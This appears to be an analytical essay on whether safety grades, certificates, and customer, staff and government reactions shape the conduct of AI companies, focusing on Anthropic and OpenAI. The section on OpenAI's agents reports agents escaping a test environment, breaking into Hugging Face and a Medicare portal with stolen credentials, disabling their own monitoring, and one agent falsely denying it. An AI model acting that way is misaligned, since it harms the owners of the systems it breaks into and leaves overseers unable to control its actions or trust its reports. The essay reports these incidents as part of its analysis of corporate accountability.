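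A more hopeful reading is that written policies and public grades made the retreat visible. Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy. The company also replaced the pledge with more reporting. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that it thinks add significant risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress against them. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather a company admit what it won't do than leave in place a promise it plans to get out of.

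Criticism has also led to small improvements. After readers complained that parts of the February policy were unclear, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. But the promise to delay still depends on competitors, and the July version of the policy keeps the appendix about competitors.

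The Safety Index was only partly responsible for drawing attention to the weakened pledges. Anthropic announced its new policy in February, and the press covered it at once, five months before the Institute published its grades. Laws in California and the EU now require large developers to publish safety frameworks or submit reports on them, so developers would probably keep disclosing much of this information without the grades.

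The pessimistic reading therefore fits the evidence better, at least for the promise to pause. Companies might have weakened their pledges sooner or further without public scrutiny, though nobody can observe that. Anthropic did delay training a model in November 2026, when its policy did not clearly require it to. But outsiders can rely much less on a company that pauses when it chooses than on one that has promised to pause at a known threshold.

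### Would buyers pay for a trustworthy certificate?

If grades have so little effect, it may be because buyers can't use them. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars leave the market.

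Suppose businesses would pay $120 for an AI service from a careful developer and $80 for one from a careless developer. Providing the service costs the careful developer $90 and the careless one $70. If half the developers are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay about $100. The careful developer then makes $10 per sale and the careless one $30, so careful developers have a reason to become careless. If a certificate let buyers tell them apart, the careful developer would make $30 and the careless one $10. Being careful would then be more profitable, as long as the certificate cost less than $20 per sale.

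Investors seem to have the same difficulty as buyers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Voluntary disclosure may not help enough, because a company that describes its weaknesses reveals them to regulators, rivals and people who want to sue it, while a company that says little avoids this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore propose that independent organisations inspect AI systems in use and award certificates at several levels. The lowest level would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already collect, and higher levels would require increasingly strong evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

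A comparison of ten existing standards, laws and labels found that only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gave buyers a strong, easily understood signal. None of the ten required proof that a system does any good. Focusing on results is an improvement on Responsible Care, whose auditors certified only management systems.

Measuring results works poorly for rare disasters, however, because even a careless developer will get through most years without one. Inspectors would need to judge the danger directly, and the minimum safety standard would have to be strict enough to stop a useful but dangerous product from earning a high certificate.

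The lemons argument also works only if buyers would pay for safety they could see. If the extra $20 of care protected only strangers, buyers would pay either developer $80, and the careful one would lose $10 on every sale, however good its certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that buyers may not care enough, and say that a certificate would have to become part of purchasing rules, insurance prices and regulation to have much effect.

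The most encouraging precedent for AI safety certificates is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how well companies protect customer data. No law required it, but it spread because large businesses began to demand it from suppliers. Those businesses were protecting their own data, though, so governments would probably have to create the demand for certificates that mainly protect people other than the buyer. Connecticut took a small step in June 2026 with a law setting up a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety goals.

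## How customers, staff and governments reacted to Anthropic and OpenAI

Since 2024, customers, employees and governments have acted several times on news about Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's staff helped get a contract clause removed within a week, and American consumers briefly made Anthropic's Claude the country's most downloaded app. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for the decision those consumers liked.

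### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Shares often made up most of an employee's pay, so refusing could cost millions of dollars. In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company warned him that he might be unable to sell his shares. OpenAI was private, so staff could usually sell only when the company organised a sale.

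The first article appeared on Friday, May 17, and Vox's sources said it caused a "firestorm" inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. On Wednesday, executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to The Star's *OpenAI leaders address staff concerns over equity, Scarlett Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, OpenAI dropped the clause and promised not to cancel anyone's shares. It also released most former staff from their promises not to disparage the company, except where it had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In June, it let former staff take part in share sales on equal terms, according to Fortune (2024), though CNBC found that it could still put current staff first in some cases.

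The press and the staff probably deserve most of the credit for how quickly OpenAI dropped the clause. OpenAI might have dropped it anyway, since its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But the clause dated from 2019, and OpenAI was still pressing people to sign that spring. Altman said he hadn't known about it, although Vox found his signature on company documents from 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Two Democratic lawmakers, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman only after the reversal, so their letter can't explain its speed.

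The staff were protecting their own money, and the company could give way easily. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, so it gave up only the threat of doing so. Another complaint from the same month would have been much harder to resolve. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team studying how to control very capable AI. The team's two leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". CNBC reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got the promised computing power. That story also made headlines, but OpenAI did not restore the team.

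Outsiders also struggled to check how complete the reversal was. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* notes that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release, and anyone still bound by an agreement might be unable to say so. Investors don't seem to have minded much, as OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in February 2024 to $157 billion that October.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

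Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic lost the contract on Friday, February 27, 2026, shortly after President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States.

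Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives daily estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. The changes from the day before were:

| | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: US downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude: US daily users | +12% | +5% |
| Claude: revenue from subscriptions bought in the app | +28% | +25% |
| ChatGPT: US downloads | +14% | −13% |
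| ChatGPT: US daily users | – | −13% |
| ChatGPT: US uninstalls | – | +295% |

Google's Gemini had no part in the dispute, and its downloads grew by only 9%, so a general rise in demand for AI apps can't explain Claude's jump. Publicity might explain some of it, since people may try an app just because it is in the news. The ChatGPT uninstalls are the best evidence that people were judging OpenAI's conduct, because curiosity about Claude is no reason to delete ChatGPT.

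OpenAI's losses look smaller relative to its size. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below the previous week, so part of Saturday's 13% fall was probably an ordinary weekend dip. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1% of them had switched, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. A boycott like this can greatly increase a small competitor's audience without doing much to deter its target. This one did at least embarrass OpenAI, since Altman conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the deal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

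### How long the shift lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by March 9, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Claude's gains in paid subscriptions lasted longer. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports an analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers. It found that the number of people paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, and continued to grow after a spike in March. ChatGPT still had far more users and was better at keeping new ones.

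The dispute doesn't explain the whole 75%. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) also mentions the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*, consumers were already spending record amounts between January and February. 9to5Mac reports that Claude first entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, two weeks before Anthropic lost its contract. It had dropped out of the top 20 by February 22, which suggests that the advertisements alone had only a brief effect on downloads.

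ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* reports that Claude had about 4 million daily mobile users at the start of the year, 5 million in early February and 11.3 million on March 2. Most of that growth came in the month of both the advertisements and the dispute, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

### Twelvefold growth in revenue

Anthropic's total revenue is even weaker evidence. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first. It had therefore more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and only the last month of that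 period came after the break with the Pentagon.

Consumers can't account for most of the growth either. At $20 a month, a common subscription price, an extra $15.6 billion a quarter would take 260 million new subscribers. ChatGPT had 50 million subscribers in total in February. Most of Anthropic's new revenue must have come from businesses, many of which use Claude to write software.

Some of those businesses may have chosen Claude because they trust Anthropic. Amodei has said that the company's focus on safety reassures corporate buyers. But Anthropic's accounts don't distinguish these customers from those who chose Claude because it programs well. To isolate the effect of reputation, researchers would need to compare similar customers who did and didn't care about the dispute. Without the dispute, defence contractors might also have bought more, and revenue might have grown faster.

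### What the government did

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. The lost $200 million contract was small, about what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cites an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that defence contracts made up perhaps 5% of the company's business. The larger danger was that other customers would stay away too. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus of lost revenue and damage to its reputation.

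The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).
- On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says the majority found sufficient grounds for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

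On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Consumers and the Pentagon both knew that Anthropic had refused to drop its two limits, but many consumers saw the refusal as a sign of integrity, while the Pentagon concluded that it couldn't rely on the company. A more accurate score would not have settled this, because they disagreed about what a good company does. Rutt's question about who chooses the weights becomes a practical problem when a government takes part.

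The designation is also the clearest example so far of Rönn's chain of sanctions being tried on an AI developer. The Pentagon, a powerful customer, pressed its suppliers to stop using the developer's product. But it did so because the developer had insisted on limits, whereas Rönn wants sanctions for developers that are too reckless. Any organization large enough to act as an anchor can use the same pressure for its own purposes.

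Consumers' approval was also selective. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training in the same week as the dispute, which doesn't seem to have put new subscribers off. Its limits also allow more military work than many of them may have realised. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports linking Anthropic's technology to an attack on an Iranian school that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's limits, because a human made the final decision. Consumer subscriptions kept growing for at least two months after the reports. This suggests that customers respond more readily to a simple public refusal than to a complicated question about responsibility. It doesn't prove that they ignore harm to strangers, because the link to the attack is unconfirmed.

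In June, the government ordered Anthropic to shut down two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a disputed way of getting around their safeguards. The Next Web suggests this clash also helped Claude with consumers. The card data end in mid-May, so they can't show whether it did.

### OpenAI's agents escape

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

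Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

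The most serious political consequences were in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

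In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes made since then. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written safety argument and a review before staff start using a new model, and again before the public does.

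These changes took more work than publishing a document, which was how most companies had responded to poor grades. But reputation is only one possible reason for them. An agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its owner to lawsuits and new laws, and a company that can't contain its own models is itself in danger. OpenAI would have had good reasons to fix the problem even if nobody outside had known about it.

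### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, the day the second pause ended, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but didn't reveal what the information was.

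*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the different account that the researchers gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its commercial interests. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

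Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an outside evaluator.

OpenAI gave up the exit agreements within six days of the first report about them, but it was still defending the firings eight days after they were first reported. The agreements had threatened the savings of nearly everyone at the company. The firings directly affected three people, and many of their colleagues may agree that a company should protect confidential information.

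### Whether openness paid

OpenAI got little obvious reward for publishing its incidents. Each disclosure produced more bad headlines, and a rival that published nothing would have looked safer. Readers can't conclude from a list of 19 cases that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than other companies' agents unless those companies look for such incidents as hard and report them as fully.

Suppose publishing an incident costs a company $20 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost $100 million. A company that cares only about profit will publish if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%. That chance is fairly high when an agent breaks into someone else's system, because the victim may notice. It is much lower when an agent switches off its monitoring inside the company, since only employees and invited evaluators are likely to find out. How much a company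 can hide therefore depends partly on how employees who talk to evaluators are treated.

The Australian government learned of the incident about three months late, so its reaction doesn't show that openness was a mistake. Nobody knows how it would have reacted to a prompt warning. The best policy for OpenAI may have been to tell the victim immediately and the public soon afterwards. A public score would encourage this only if it distinguished companies that report their own failures from those that wait for someone else to discover them.

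### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said nothing had gone wrong to prompt the delay. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

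OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days but covered both training and evaluation of its strongest models, while Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of how much a company gives up by pausing. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

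A voluntary delay is still better evidence of a company's priorities than a pause it could hardly avoid. The delay could also be good publicity for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic might have had a use for the spare computing power, since it blamed expensive computing contracts for an operating loss in the third quarter. There is no evidence that either was the reason for the delay. Customers and investors have had only a few days to respond, so it is too early to tell whether the delay will help or hurt the company.

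### Where researchers choose to work

Safety concerns have influenced where some well-known researchers work. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Fortune (2025) reports that Leike joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI in 2024, and that Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher who moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about OpenAI's practices.

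The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Google DeepMind kept 78%, though it has scored lower than Anthropic in every edition of the Safety Index. Pay, share value and product appeal probably also affect where people choose to work, and these figures can't separate their effects from that of safety.

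A company known for being careful can also attract employees who are quick to object when it disappoints them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic researcher quit in 2026, warning that the leading AI companies are "gambling with our lives".

Resignations by safety-minded staff can hurt a company, but they may also leave it under less pressure from its remaining workforce. In 2024, Fortune noted that OpenAI's new recruits often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas many early employees had come from AI research or safety. People who joined to build a business are probably less likely to resign over a skipped safety test.

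Staff with a lot of bargaining power don't necessarily use it to push for safety, either. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid", most of the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft, and he was chief executive again within days.

### Whether warnings hurt the company that gives them

Anthropic may also damage its own image by talking so much about danger. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry*, Gioino (2026) argues that a company that keeps promising safety reminds people that they have something to fear. By the 1930s, American airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in December 1988 a bomb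 on one of its planes killed 270 people.

The comparison with airlines has a weakness. Airlines can keep quiet about safety because passengers assume regulators have checked every plane, but no agency checks AI models that way. A careful AI developer that says nothing about safety gives customers no reason to prefer it. The events of February 2026 also count against the argument, since a company known for its warnings gained customers by acting on them.

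Gioino's argument is more convincing for the industry as a whole. In a Gallup survey that Gioino cites, nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. If Anthropic's warnings contribute to such views, its competitors share the damage, while Anthropic gets most of the benefit of looking careful. Amodei rejects this explanation and says people distrust AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The surveys show only that opinion has worsened, not which explanation is right.

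Anthropic can't avoid discussing the dangers of its technology now that it plans to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business.
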